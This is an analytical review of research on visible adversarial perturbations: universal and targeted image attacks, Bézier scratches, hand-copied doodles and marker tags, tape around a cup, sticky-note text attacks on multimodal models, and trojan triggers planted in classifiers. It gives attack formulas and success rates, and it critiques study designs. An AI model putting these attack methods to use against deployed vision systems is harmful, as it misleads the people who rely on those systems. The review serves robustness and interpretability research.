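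Their first attack is designed to make a network mistake an entire class for another, such as every ostrich for a German shepherd. Each step uses a random batch of images, half from the source class and half from other classes. It adjusts the perturbation to make the network more likely to label the ostriches as German shepherds, while helping the other images keep their correct labels. With changes of up to 15/255, the perturbations fooled four ordinary networks on 71% to 86% of new source-class images, averaged over ten pairs of classes. They also gave the target label to 24% to 37% of images from other classes, so the effect was only partly limited to the source class.

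Akhtar and colleagues then dropped the restriction to one source class to find out what a network associates with a label. This version pushes a varied set of images towards the same label, starting from a "seed" image. From time to time it passes the perturbation itself through the network, finds the regions where the convolutional layers respond most strongly, multiplies those regions by five and sets the rest to zero. After many rounds, patterns emerge that the researchers describe as features of the target in "a primitive and subtle form". One example is a set of nail-like patterns from VGG-16, an ordinary network.

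This method complements the one by Menn and colleagues. Averaging over many networks with the photograph fixed preserves what the photograph contributes, which in an untargeted attack is the original object. Optimising over many photographs with the network and label fixed preserves what the label contributes, so only this approach can show what a network associates with its mistaken answer. But its refinement step repeatedly amplifies the parts that the network already responds to, and the result is no longer the kind of perturbation an attacker would use. It is evidence that an ordinary network contains some recognisable features of a nail, but it doesn't show that a typical attack towards "nail" works by drawing them.

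Attacks on many networks at once provide some support for the generation effect. Liu and colleagues made perturbations of 8/255 towards "cat", "car", "ship", "deer" and "bird", and reported that, judged by eye, the patterns looked more like their targets as they added networks. They found that simply averaging the gradients of many ordinary networks at each step shrank the combined gradient towards zero, and they suspect that these gradients point in roughly random directions and carry little meaning. Their main attack avoids the problem by favouring directions that the networks' gradients have in common, so it is more likely to find shared shapes but less representative of an attack on one network.

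### Structure that depicts nothing

A perturbation can also follow a predictable pattern without depicting anything. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trace some perturbations to how a network stores its classes. The last layer represents each class as a direction in an internal space. With ten classes and only two dimensions, the directions have to overlap, so pushing an image towards one class also changes the scores of others. In their example, a perturbation that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

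The researchers predicted these side effects from the last layer's weights alone. For each attack, they compared the predicted and actual effects of the perturbation on every class except the original and the mistaken one. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 when they restricted the network to two dimensions for its ten classes, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. Overlap therefore explains little in a network with enough dimensions to keep its classes apart. However, overlap can arise even without a deliberate restriction. With strong weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, the correlation reached 0.79 in an otherwise ordinary network.

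Networks trained from different random starting points developed similar overlaps, apparently because classes that look alike end up close together. This could help explain why perturbations transfer, and it means that averaging could preserve patterns caused by these overlaps as well as a picture of the object. Stevinson and colleagues measured scores and weights but did not test what people see. A perturbation to a photograph of a truck can raise the score for "ship" in a way that is predictable from the weights and still look like grain.

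## Drawing tests: perturbations made of lines and copied by hand

Anyone can see a black line drawn across a photograph, so studies of stroke-based perturbations test whether a person can copy the lines accurately enough to fool the classifier again. In a drawing test, a computer finds lines that change the classifier's answer, a person redraws them on a clean copy of the picture, and the experimenter runs the result through the classifier. Most copies fooled the classifier when people drew on a screen. When people used marker pens on paper, success depended heavily on whether the computer had allowed for copying errors when choosing the lines.

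### Describing a drawing with a few numbers

An attacker who can change every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 numbers to choose. A smooth line needs far fewer. Drawing software commonly uses Bézier curves, whose shape depends on a handful of control points. With four points, P₁ to P₄, the curve is

B(x) = (1 − x)³P₁ + 3x(1 − x)²P₂ + 3x²(1 − x)P₃ + x³P₄

As x goes from 0 to 1, B(x) moves from P₁ to P₄. The curve bends towards the two middle points, usually without touching them. For example, the points (0, 0), (0, 100), (100, 100) and (100, 0) give an arch whose midpoint is at (50, 75). Each curve has four points with two coordinates each, so 24 numbers are enough to define three curves.

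Because so few numbers describe a drawing, an attacker can search for a good one by trial and error. In *Adversarial Scratches*, Giulivi, Jere and colleagues (2022) did this with curves one pixel wide. Each scratch has three control points and a colour, which makes nine numbers. Their program draws scratches on the photograph and uses the classifier's scores to choose the next attempt, so it doesn't need the model's weights. Three scratches of up to 133 pixels each, together covering at most 0.8% of a 224 × 224 image, fooled ResNet-50 on 97.9% of 1,000 photographs within 10,000 attempts.

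A single scratch with the same total allowance succeeded on 89.6%, and using four or five scratches was no better than using three. Curvature made little difference, since straight lines succeeded on 96.3%. Colour mattered more, as success fell to 92.4% with shades of grey and to 87.7% with colours taken from the photograph.

The number of attempts suggests that the lines don't need very careful placement. Half of the successful attacks took 27 attempts or fewer. On photographs of traffic signs, with the scratches confined to the sign, half took six or fewer. If every attempt had the same chance of success, those medians would correspond to chances of about 2.5% and 11% per attempt. The program learns from earlier attempts, so its first, nearly arbitrary scratches probably do worse, but some photographs evidently need little more than a few bright lines. A test of specially designed drawings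 should therefore include arbitrary lines of the same length as a control. Neither of the two studies of hand copying described below reports such a control.

Giulivi and colleagues also tried their scratches on Microsoft's online captioning service in September 2021. They used one photograph of a plane in the sky and changed its caption substantially within six attempts. They designed the scratches for physical objects and suggested that someone could "in principle" apply them with a marker or a spray can, but they tested them only on digital images and asked no one to copy them by hand.

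### Finding curves with gradients

*Adversarial Doodles* uses black curves 1.5 pixels wide and assumes that the attacker has the model's weights. Gradients can then guide the search, but only if the program can calculate how the classifier's score changes when a control point moves. Ordinary rasterisation, the step that turns a curve into pixels, makes this difficult. If each pixel is either inked or not, moving a control point slightly usually leaves the same pixels inked, so the score doesn't change and the gradient is zero. Moving the point a little further suddenly turns a pixel black.

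A differentiable rasteriser, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2020, solves this by letting pixels at the edge of a line take intermediate values. Moving a control point slightly then makes some pixels a little darker and others a little lighter, and the program can calculate how that changes the classifier's score.

The paper defines the best doodle, V*, as follows:

V* = argmin over V of ‖φ(V)‖₁

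subject to: argmaxₖ fₖ(ψ(X, V; t)) ≠ s for every t drawn from T

where ψ(X, V; t) = X ⊙ (1 − t(φ(V)))

Here X is the photograph, s is its correct label and V contains the coordinates of all the control points. The rasteriser φ turns those coordinates into a map with 1 at each inked pixel and 0 elsewhere, so ‖φ(V)‖₁ is the number of inked pixels. The function t displaces the drawing slightly, and T is the range of allowed displacements. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, which makes inked pixels black and leaves the others unchanged. The classifier's score for class k is fₖ. The program looks for the drawing with the least ink that still produces a wrong label at every position within a small range.

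### Allowing for a copyist's errors

People never copy a drawing exactly. A doodle that works only in one precise position would fail in human hands, so the program practises on displaced versions. The technique is called expectation over transformation, and Athalye and colleagues published it in 2018 as a way to make adversarial objects that survive changes such as a new viewing angle. Instead of optimising the result for one exact image, the attacker optimises the average result over the variations expected in practice. For doodles, this means choosing V to make

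E over t of [log fₛ(ψ(X, V; t))]

as low as possible, where E is the average and fₛ is the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The variations are random affine transformations, which can shift, rotate, stretch or slant the drawing. They apply to the curves only, and the photograph stays where it is.

No program can check every possible displacement, so each step uses ten random ones:

L = Σ log fₛ(ψ(X, V; t_b)) + α · ‖φ(V)‖₁ / (H·W)

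The sum runs over the ten displacements t₁ to t₁₀. The second term penalizes the inked share of the image, which has height H and width W. It applies only after the program has found a doodle that works, because trying to fool the classifier and reduce the ink together from the start often failed. After each update, the program tests the doodle on ten new random displacements. If the classifier errs on all ten and the doodle is the smallest so far, the program keeps it. The program runs 10,000 updates, which takes about half an hour per image on a single graphics processor.

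The penalty on inked area is weak. The researchers set α to 1, so cutting the inked area from 2% of the image to 1% lowers L by 0.01. L falls by the same amount if the model's confidence on each of the ten displaced versions drops by a thousandth of its value, for example from 50% to 49.95%. The rule for deciding which doodle to keep may therefore account for much of the tendency towards small doodles.

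That rule also lets through some fragile doodles. A doodle that fails for one displacement in ten still passes ten random checks about 35% of the time. The program can check thousands of slightly different doodles and keep the smallest that passes, so some of the doodles it keeps have probably passed by luck. Copies of those doodles can fail even if the copyist's errors are within the range the program tested.

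### Copying on a screen

The researchers tested their doodles on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes. They avoided ImageNet because many of its 1,000 classes are so similar that an untargeted attack could succeed too easily. They attacked two classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. The second is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. ResNet-50 classified 92% of photographs correctly, and ViT-B/32 classified 95% correctly. For each classifier, the researchers chose 400 photographs that it got right and looked for doodles of one curve and doodles of three.

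They then recruited 20 people aged 32 to 68 to copy the doodles that had worked. Each person saw the computer's version on a screen and redrew it freehand on the photograph, using an image editor on their own computer or tablet. Eleven of them used Microsoft Paint.

| Classifier | Curves | Computer drawings that worked, of 400 | Human copies that worked | Share of attempted copies that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
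| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 | 52 | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 | 208 | 84% |
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 53 | 35 | 66% |
| ViT-B/32 | 3 | 171 | 131 | 77% |

These counts come from the paper's results table. The text at one point gives 53 and 171 as the numbers of successful human copies for ResNet-50, but those are the numbers of computer drawings that fooled ViT-B/32.

The last column shows how often doodles still worked after people copied them. People copied only doodles that had already worked, so an attacker starting with an arbitrary photograph would succeed less often. With three curves, the whole process succeeded on 208 of 400 photographs (52%) for ResNet-50 and 131 of 400 (33%) for ViT-B/32. With a single curve, it succeeded on 13% and 9%, respectively.

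Three curves were much more effective than one and no harder to copy successfully. It is less certain whether the classifiers differed in how well copies survived. With three curves, the gap of about eight percentage points is close to what chance could produce in samples of this size. The one-curve figure for ViT-B/32 comes from only 53 copies, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way.

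Only one person copied each doodle, so the results can't separate careless copying from doodles that were hard to copy. Participants also drew digitally, on the same image file that the classifier later received, with no paper, camera or change of lighting in between.

The researchers repeated the experiment without the random displacements to see whether these had helped. They report that the displacements significantly increased the number of successful human copies without reducing the number of computer drawings that worked. The results appear in a bar chart and the text gives no figures, so it is hard to say how large the benefit was.

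The paper also examines failed copies with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most support a classifier's answer. The highlighted area was about the same as for the computer's drawing when a copy worked, but had often moved a long way when a copy failed. This is a weak explanation of the failures, because Grad-CAM is normally applied to the answer the classifier gives, and a failed copy by definition gets a different answer from the computer's drawing. One would therefore expect the highlighted area to change whatever caused the failure.

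Another doubt is that some of the successful doodles, as the researchers admit, destroy the meaning of the image. A classifier has not been fooled in any interesting sense if people can't recognise the picture either. The lines are thin, and three of them, each crossing most of a 224-pixel image, cover only about 2% of it. People could presumably still name most of the objects, but nobody tested this.

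### Copying with a marker pen

*Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* (Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested perturbations on paper. Its "adversarial tags", named after graffiti, consist of straight black lines as thick as those a whiteboard marker makes on an A4 sheet. To build a tag, the program adds ten random lines every 100 steps, measures how strongly the loss responds to small movements of each line's endpoints, and keeps the most responsive lines, up to one more than before. It also adjusts the lines with gradients, using a differentiable rasteriser like the one used for doodles.

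The researchers tested the tags on 500 ImageNet photographs with YOLOv8n-cls, a compact image classifier. They counted an image as "flipped" if its highest-scoring label changed.

| Lines | Images flipped |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2% |
| 4 | 54.8% |
| 9 | 81.8% |
| 12 | 87.8% |

This test is too different from the doodle test for a fair comparison, although its rates look better. ImageNet has many similar classes that a label can change to, and the paper's examples include a cockatoo relabelled as an albatross and a tree frog relabelled as a chameleon. The classifier also had low confidence in some of the original labels, giving "tree frog" only 52.4% before anyone drew on the picture. Getting the model to give a particular wrong label was difficult even on a computer, and tags drawn on paper for this purpose did not work particularly well either.

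To allow for errors in hand copying, Khachaturov and colleagues used a "robust loss", which adds up the loss over several imperfect versions of the tag, usually four. In each version, the program randomly moves the line endpoints by up to 2.5% of the image size in either direction, or about 6 pixels in a 224-pixel image. It also erases a quarter of the inked pixels to imitate faint ink and poor scanning.

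This is expectation over transformation with a different model of human error. The doodle program moves the drawing as a whole, so the curves keep their relative positions. The tag program moves the endpoints separately, so it also accounts for a line that lands too close to its neighbour or comes out too short. People make both kinds of error. The drawing research cited in the paper found that people often get proportions wrong by 20% to 30%. On a 100-pixel line, that is at least 20 pixels, well beyond what the program allows for, although someone drawing on a photograph can use the objects in it as a guide.

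In the user study, four participants each copied four sets of 20 tags onto printed photographs with a black marker. Two of the sets were untargeted, one made with the robust loss and one without. Each page also included an untouched print of the same photograph. The researchers scanned the pages and ran the pictures through the classifier.

Printing and scanning alone changed many labels, and only 65.9% of the untouched prints kept their original one. To avoid attributing these changes to the drawn lines, the researchers kept only the cases in which the untouched print had retained its label and the computer's version of the tag had changed it.

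In those cases, hand-drawn copies changed the label 77.8% of the time with the robust loss and 46.2% without it. The filter doesn't remove all the effects of scanning, since the print that someone drew on might have changed its label even without the drawing, though the print beside it did not. But this affects both kinds of tag, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them. The scanned copy received the same wrong label as the computer's version much less often, 25.9% of the time with the robust loss and 7.7% without it.

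The results also depended on the number of lines. The paper gives only percentages, but the smallest whole numbers that fit all of them are shown in brackets:

| Method | 3 to 7 lines | 8 to 12 lines | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| without allowance for error | 62.5% (10 of 16) | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 46.2% (18 of 39) |
| with allowance for error | 100% (8 of 8) | 68.4% (13 of 19) | 77.8% (21 of 27) |

Tags with more lines worked more often on the computer but less reliably when drawn by hand. If the rates carried over from one experiment to the other, a four-line tag would work about 55% of the time (54.8% × 100%) and a nine-line tag about 56% (81.8% × 68.4%), so the extra lines would barely help an attacker.

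The researchers suggest that people struggle to copy many lines accurately. That is plausible, but the program can stop before reaching its maximum number of lines, so the tags with many lines may also belong to photographs on which the classifier was harder to fool. If the reconstructed counts are right, they are also too small to rule out chance for either row on its own. There is stronger evidence that allowing for error helps, though the copies came from only four people and 20 photographs per set, and copies of the same picture are not independent.

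The doodle study found no such drawback, but it tested at most three curves. Its copyists also worked on a screen, so their drawings went directly to the classifier. The difference between the 84% for ResNet-50 and the 77.8% for tags on paper therefore shouldn't be read as the effect of using paper.

### Tape around a paper cup

Khachaturov and colleagues then tested a real object, a paper cup. They photographed it and computed lines for the area around it. Four students without artistic training looked at a printout and reproduced the lines with black tape, which the researchers could peel off between participants. The classifier had labelled the original scene "beer glass" with a score of 87%. With the tape added, the labels included "bucket" and "paintbrush". The researchers report that every replication changed the label, even when the tape was noticeably out of position.

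The lines never touched the cup, so the tape cannot have worked by hiding part of it. This test therefore complements the drawings on photographs, where lines may cross the object. It provides little evidence that the robust loss helps, because the tape also worked when participants followed designs made without that loss. The exact label was again unpredictable. The computer's version without the robust loss produced "nail", while its four taped copies produced "bucket" twice and "paintbrush" twice.

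The paper cup was also mislabeled as a beer glass before the tape was added, so the tape replaced one wrong label with another. The test involved a single scene. The paper reports no trial with the same amount of tape in arbitrary places, so we can't tell how much the computed positions mattered.

### Two claims to be first

The two 2023 papers make overlapping claims to be first. *Adversarial Doodles* describes itself as, to its authors' knowledge, "the first to attack image classifiers by human-drawn strokes". Khachaturov and colleagues claim the first method for making real-world adversarial examples with only a marker pen. The doodle study tested curves copied by 20 people on two classifiers, all on screens, while the tag study used ink on paper and tape on a table.

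Neither paper was the first to attack a model with lines. Giulivi and colleagues had already used Bézier curves, and *Adversarial Doodles* acknowledges this, giving as its main difference that its attacks still work after people copy them. Outside image classification, Boloor and He (2019), in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on simulated roads to attack models that turn a camera image directly into driving commands. The lines were highly effective when the car was supposed to turn right but less so when it was driving straight. A longer study, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), used such lines to steer the simulated car along a path of the attacker's choice. The designs were simple enough to paint on a real road, but they were painted only in software. The new step in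 2023 was to have people copy the lines and to count how many copies still worked.

### Strokes on newer models

Computer-drawn strokes still fool standard image classifiers. In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) cover parts of a photograph with short, rotated rectangles, typically 24 pixels long and one or two wide. Their program adds one stroke at a time, choosing the best of 25 random candidates, then replaces earlier strokes with better ones. It needs the classifier's scores but not its weights. With strokes nominally covering 2% of the image, it fooled ResNet-50 on 98.4% of 500 ImageNet photographs. Its success rate exceeded 95% on each of six other classifiers, including four transformers or more modern convolutional networks.

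The nominal 2% coverage understates the ink on difficult photographs. The program stops adding strokes when the average coverage across the whole batch reaches 2%, and photographs that fooled the model early stay in that average with little ink. If four-fifths of the batch fooled the model at 0.5% coverage, the rest could reach 8% before the average reached 2%, unless they first hit a separate limit on the number of strokes. Even 2% of a 224 × 224 image is about 21 separate strokes of 24 by 2 pixels. People copying tags did worse with eight to twelve lines than with three to seven, so drawings like these would probably be hard to reproduce by hand. Gupta and colleagues do not assume that anyone can reproduce them physically.

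All seven of those classifiers use designs from 2022 or earlier. There appears to be no published test of doodles or tags, hand-copied or not, on the multimodal models of 2025 and 2026, which answer in words when asked about a picture. The nearest evidence is on handwritten words, from *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025). Nine contributors wrote misleading words on sticky notes, placed the notes next to objects and took 1,162 photographs. A model then had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note, such as "clock" and "taxi".

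| Model | Accuracy with the writing covered | Accuracy with the writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The researchers digitally painted over the writing in the colour of the note. The note was present in both versions, so the drop must come from the writing. Some handmade marks could therefore still mislead these models, though three of the models were only slightly affected. But a sticky note misleads a model that can read, and the wrong answer is written on it in plain English. A doodle contains no words, so we can't use these figures to predict how such models would respond to one.

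## Rule tests: whether a visible shape explains the error

People can copy lines that fool a classifier, but a successful copy doesn't show why the lines work. *Adversarial Doodles* claims that the shapes reveal something about the classifier, and supports this with three written rules that link a drawing to a particular mistake. It gives only a few example pictures for each rule and no success rates. Studies of other visible patterns have tested people's interpretations more strictly and found that they were often wrong, even when the pattern was easy to describe.

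### Three rules without success rates

The researchers looked through hand-copied doodles that had fooled ResNet-50 and put what they saw into words:

- Three small circles on a helicopter make the classifier answer "airplane".
- One curve on a leopard's body makes it answer "mayfly".
- One line on a wrench makes it answer "umbrella".

They then added drawings to other photographs of helicopters, leopards and wrenches, following the rule instead of copying a computer's design. They show pictures in which the classifier made the predicted mistake. This is a real attempt at a rule test, because the rule had to work on photographs that weren't used to find it.

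But the paper doesn't report how many photographs the researchers tried or how many drawings failed. If a rule worked on one new photograph in five, someone who drew on 15 would expect three successes, enough to fill a row of examples. The paper also doesn't explain whether the person drawing could see the classifier's answer and try again.

Two of the rules are also very loose. For example, almost any single curve drawn across a leopard counts as "one curve on the leopard's body". The doodle program found a working single curve for only 16% of ResNet-50's photographs, even with up to three starting points for each. A casually drawn curve can therefore work reliably only if leopard photographs are much easier to disrupt than average. That is possible, especially since the program also required its curves to still work when shifted slightly. But if nearly any curve works on a leopard, the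 rule is evidence that leopard photographs are fragile and shows nothing about the shape of the curve.

The paper reports no control drawings, such as three short lines on a helicopter. This matters most for the helicopter rule, because helicopters look like aeroplanes and Caltech-101 has about 800 photographs of aeroplanes but fewer than 100 of helicopters. A classifier that can no longer recognise a helicopter may well output "airplane" whatever the marks look like. "Mayfly" and "umbrella" are less expected labels, so they would be better evidence if they recurred. For the leopards, the paper's text first gives the predicted label as "airplane" and then as "mayfly", which matches the caption. This is probably a slip, but the rule can't be tested without a single predicted outcome.

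The researchers also knew the classifier's wrong label when they described each doodle. Someone who knows the label is "airplane" may see three circles as windows or engines when they might otherwise see wheels. Testing whether the circles suggest an airplane would require showing the doodles to people who didn't know the label, and the researchers report no such test.

### Adding a feature or hiding one

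A doodle could fool a classifier by adding evidence for the wrong class. The line on the wrench, for example, might resemble the shaft of an umbrella. A doodle could also remove evidence for the right class by covering or breaking up a part of the object that the classifier relies on, so that another class scores highest. The doodle's shape explains the error only if the doodle adds evidence. If it only hides part of the object, a blot in the same place should work as well.

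In the paper's most detailed explanation, the doodle causes the error by hiding part of the object. A doodle made ResNet-50 label a crab "ant", and the researchers compared Grad-CAM's attention maps for the two labels. On the original photograph, the classifier relied on the lower left of the crab. The doodle covered that part, and the highlighted area moved to one of the crab's legs. The researchers conclude that the classifier chose the label "ant" because the leg looks like an ant's leg. In that account, the ant-like feature was already in the photograph, which counts against the idea that the doodle's own shape explains the error.

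Attention maps are weak evidence for either explanation. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested 16 methods that highlight important parts of an image, including Guided Grad-CAM. They trained classifiers to give a certain wrong answer whenever a certain patch appeared, so they knew which part of the image caused the error. Then they measured how well each map matched the patch's position. Only one method, occlusion, consistently did better than a simple edge detector. Occlusion experiments on the classifier directly by covering one part of the image at a time and recording how the score changes.

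Experiments with other marks suggest that both explanations are sometimes right. For example, the tape around the paper cup hid no part of the cup. But when Gupta and colleagues replaced the rectangular strokes in their attack with circles and ellipses of about the same area, these also worked well. The outline of the individual marks therefore seems to matter little, at least when a program can choose where to put them.

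Their targeted attacks are more informative. With strokes nominally covering 1% of the image, they made ResNet-50 give some wrong label for 92.8% of photographs and a randomly chosen wrong label for 31.8%. The second task is harder under either explanation, since only one of 999 wrong labels counts. But covering parts of a photograph would hardly ever produce a randomly chosen label, so the 31.8% rate means that strokes can add evidence for a class. However, these strokes were only six pixels long, and covering 1% of a 224 × 224 image takes about 84 of them. That many strokes can vary in far more ways than three black curves, so the result doesn't show that doodles also add evidence.

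A mark can support a useful rule without depicting anything. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) reports that one plain black or white sticker in the right place can make a classifier misread a street sign with up to 90% confidence. The researchers also found coordinates where one or two stickers made the classifier misread every sign they tested. If the same coordinates worked on signs not used to find them, the rule "a black sticker here causes an error" would explain the error.

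To separate the effect of an image region from the effect of a feature, researchers need controls for both, which *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and people can then try to name what each one responds to. When the researchers blurred the regions associated with selected features, the classifier's evidence for its answer fell more than when they blurred random regions. When they suppressed the features inside the network, the effect was much smaller and the final answers didn't change. The regions therefore mattered, but the individual features used to choose them were not decisive. Likewise, the shape of a doodle may not matter even if the doodle crosses an important part of a helicopter.

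### Transfer between the two classifiers

If three circles looked like part of an aeroplane, they should also have some effect on other classifiers. The doodle researchers took hand-copied doodles that had fooled one of their two classifiers and gave them to the other. They left out photographs that the second classifier got wrong even without a doodle. The transfer score is the share of the remaining images that the second classifier also got wrong.

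| Made for | Tested on | Curves | Score without random displacements | Score with random displacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| ViT-B/32 | ResNet-50 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| ViT-B/32 | ResNet-50 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Every score is below 0.3, and the researchers describe the doodles as not transferable. Some scores are based on few images. Only 52 copied single-curve doodles had fooled ResNet-50, so a score of 0.27 represents at most 14 photographs. The test also counted any wrong answer as a success, even if the two classifiers made different mistakes. If both classifiers associate a shape with the same class, it should cause the same mistake in both, but the paper doesn't report how often that happened. Designing the doodles to work despite random displacements raised every score, perhaps because it ruled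 out designs that depended on the exact position of a line.

Doodles can't test the "knowable noise" conjecture, which concerns visible, robust and transferable attacks on systems with human-level accuracy. Doodles are visible, and most survive hand copying, but they mostly fail to transfer. It is also unclear whether classifiers trained on 101 classes recognise a wide enough range of images to count as such systems. The conjecture therefore doesn't predict whether people will see the wrong class in a doodle.

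Low transfer makes one reason for believing the three rules less plausible, which is that the circles or the line resemble the wrong object in a way any person or classifier could recognise. The rules could still be true of ResNet-50 alone.

### Patches that people can describe

An adversarial patch is a small picture that an attacker adds to a scene, usually without trying to hide it. In a 2017 example, a colourful sticker next to a banana made classifiers label the image "toaster". *Humans can decipher adversarial images* points out that the sticker looks quite like a toaster. Such a patch is easy to recognise, but we learn little from it about the classifier's weaknesses, because we already expect a classifier to label a picture of a toaster "toaster".

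In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) looked for patches that people could describe and that showed something less obvious. They compared two patches that make a classifier mistake a bee for a fly. The first, an ordinary patch in which every pixel could change, contained fine patterns but no coherent object. They made the second by changing the internal activity of an image generator instead of the pixels, and it contained coloured circles that are easy to describe.

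Their method searches for a change δ to the generator that makes the following average as small as possible:

E over x, t, l of [L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + R]

Here x is a photograph, t is a random transformation such as a blur or rotation, and l is a random position for the patch. A inserts the patch, C is the classifier, and L is the classifier's loss for the label y that the attacker chose. The penalty R discourages fine-grained patterns. Because the average covers many photographs and positions, the patch can't depend on the details of any one picture.

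In some versions, R also rewards "disguise", which means looking realistic and resembling a class other than the target. This is meant to prevent the toaster problem, but doesn't always. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane but also has the colours and patterning of a pufferfish. The researchers note that such features are much easier to see when one knows the target, which is equally true of doodles. As a control, they pasted in patch-sized photographs of the target class. The classifier gave the target an average confidence of only 0.0024, so a small picture of the target isn't enough to explain why the attack works.

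The researchers recognised that a description could be accurate but irrelevant, since people might notice the circles while some hidden pattern in the patch causes the error. To check, they predicted that a bee plus colourful balls would be classified as "fly", and looked for an everyday object with the same feature. When they pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". A photograph of a traffic light is unlikely to contain the generated patch's hidden patterns, so this "copy/paste" test is better evidence for a description than a test with another generated patch.

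The test has weaknesses, which the researchers partly acknowledge by calling it a proof of concept. They could try up to ten natural patches for this attack, and they show the six photographs, out of 50, on which the chosen patch raised the target's score most. They don't compare the traffic light with an unrelated object of the same size, so it may have worked partly by covering the bee. Bees and flies are also similar classes, so a classifier might label a partly covered bee "fly" whatever object covers it.

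In the 2023 study, Casper and colleagues automated the search for natural patches and tried it on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. They counted a patch as successful if it raised the share of photographs given the target label by at least 50 percentage points. Of 50,000 natural patches, 6.9% were successful, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from real photographs of the target class. When they paired clothing with traffic objects, only one patch in 1,000 was successful. Natural objects can therefore cause predictable errors, but mostly between classes that already look alike.

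Some sets of successful patches were also hard to describe correctly. The patches that made the classifier mistake a redbone for a vizsla, another breed of dog, had brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass in common. Each of these features suggests a different rule, and we can't tell which is right by looking at the pictures.

### Naming planted triggers

Nobody knows the true rules an ordinary classifier follows, so a plausible explanation of its error can't be marked right or wrong. In the 2023 study, Casper and colleagues created known rules by altering ResNet-50's training so that each of 12 triggers produced a particular wrong answer. Four triggers were patches, such as a smiley face that produced "bullfrog". Another four were styles that changed the texture of the whole image, and the last four were real objects in the photograph, such as a fork that produced "cicada".

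Nine methods, including pixel-level patches and patches made with an image generator, then each produced ten pictures of what might trigger each wrong answer. The researchers showed these pictures to 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from one method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. People tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time, and none revealed the styles. The methods based on describable patches were among the best.

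Even these scores may be too high. As with Zhou and Firestone's labelling tests, people may choose an option because it resembles the picture slightly more than the others. The researchers suspect this happened with one method whose pictures looked like random noise. Planted triggers also tend to be unusually strong, so the causes of a classifier's natural errors are probably harder to find.

The planted rules also show that a true rule can have a low success rate. The fork rule is true by construction, but the fork made the classifier output "cicada" for only 30.8% of photographs. A doodle rule that failed on two-thirds of helicopters could therefore still be true, provided that other marks failed much more often.

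*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a later contest on the same classifier. One entry beat the earlier record of 49% correct choices, although styles remained hard to find. In a harder task, teams had to name four secret triggers without a list of options. Two of the five teams named all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. This is strong evidence that people can sometimes work out a true rule without being told it. But both successful methods compared the altered classifier with a normal one, which isn't possible for a doodle because it exploits a weakness the normal classifier already has.

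One of the two methods, TextCAVs, tested which words from a long list described things that affected the altered classifier but not the normal one. It used no pictures, so nobody had to recognise a shape to find the rule.

More recent results from FEUD, another of the contest's methods, show that a clear description can be misleading. FEUD generates a possible trigger, then uses one AI model to describe it in words and another to redraw it more realistically. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on planted triggers, lists FEUD's descriptions, each with an interpretability score. The score is presumably the share of people who picked the right trigger, as in the contest.

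| True trigger | Planted answer | FEUD's description | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| clownfish patch | albatross | a clownfish in the water | 0.92 |
| fork | cicada | a fork on a plate | 0.85 |
| strawberry patch | goose | a piece of fruit with a bite taken out | 0.17 |
| jaguar style | vizsla | a dog standing in the grass with a toy | 0.13 |
| apple | bucket | someone holding a blue and green object | 0.03 |

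The average over all 12 triggers is 0.45. The five descriptions in the table are equally easy to understand, and their wording doesn't show which two are correct. In the jaguar example, FEUD seems to have described the answer instead of the trigger, since a vizsla is a dog. Someone who sees an aeroplane in three circles because the classifier's answer was "airplane" could be making the same mistake.

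### What a rule should have to pass

A doodle rule is credible if someone states it in advance, tests it on unseen photographs and finds that it works better than random strokes of equal area. To test the helicopter rule, the experimenter would write down the size and position of the circles and the predicted answer, "airplane". Several people who can't see the classifier's answers would then draw the circles on new photographs that it labels correctly. The experimenter would include every drawing in the results, even the failures.

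Equal area is easy to arrange. Three circles 12 pixels across, drawn with a line 1.5 pixels wide, use about 170 pixels of ink, and so do three straight strokes 38 pixels long. The position of the controls matters too, because different positions separate the two explanations:

| Drawing | If the circles add an aeroplane feature | If they hide a helicopter feature |
|---|---|---|
| random strokes of equal area over the same part | "airplane" much less often than with circles | about as many errors as with circles |
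| the same circles away from the helicopter | "airplane" still becomes more likely | little effect |
| the same circles on photographs of other objects | "airplane" score rises | no particular rise for "airplane" |

The experimenter should count only the predicted answer as a success and report other errors separately. If the circles produced "airplane" in 30% of photographs and random strokes did so in 10%, about 60 photographs per condition would usually be enough to detect the difference, which makes this a small experiment compared with the doodle study.

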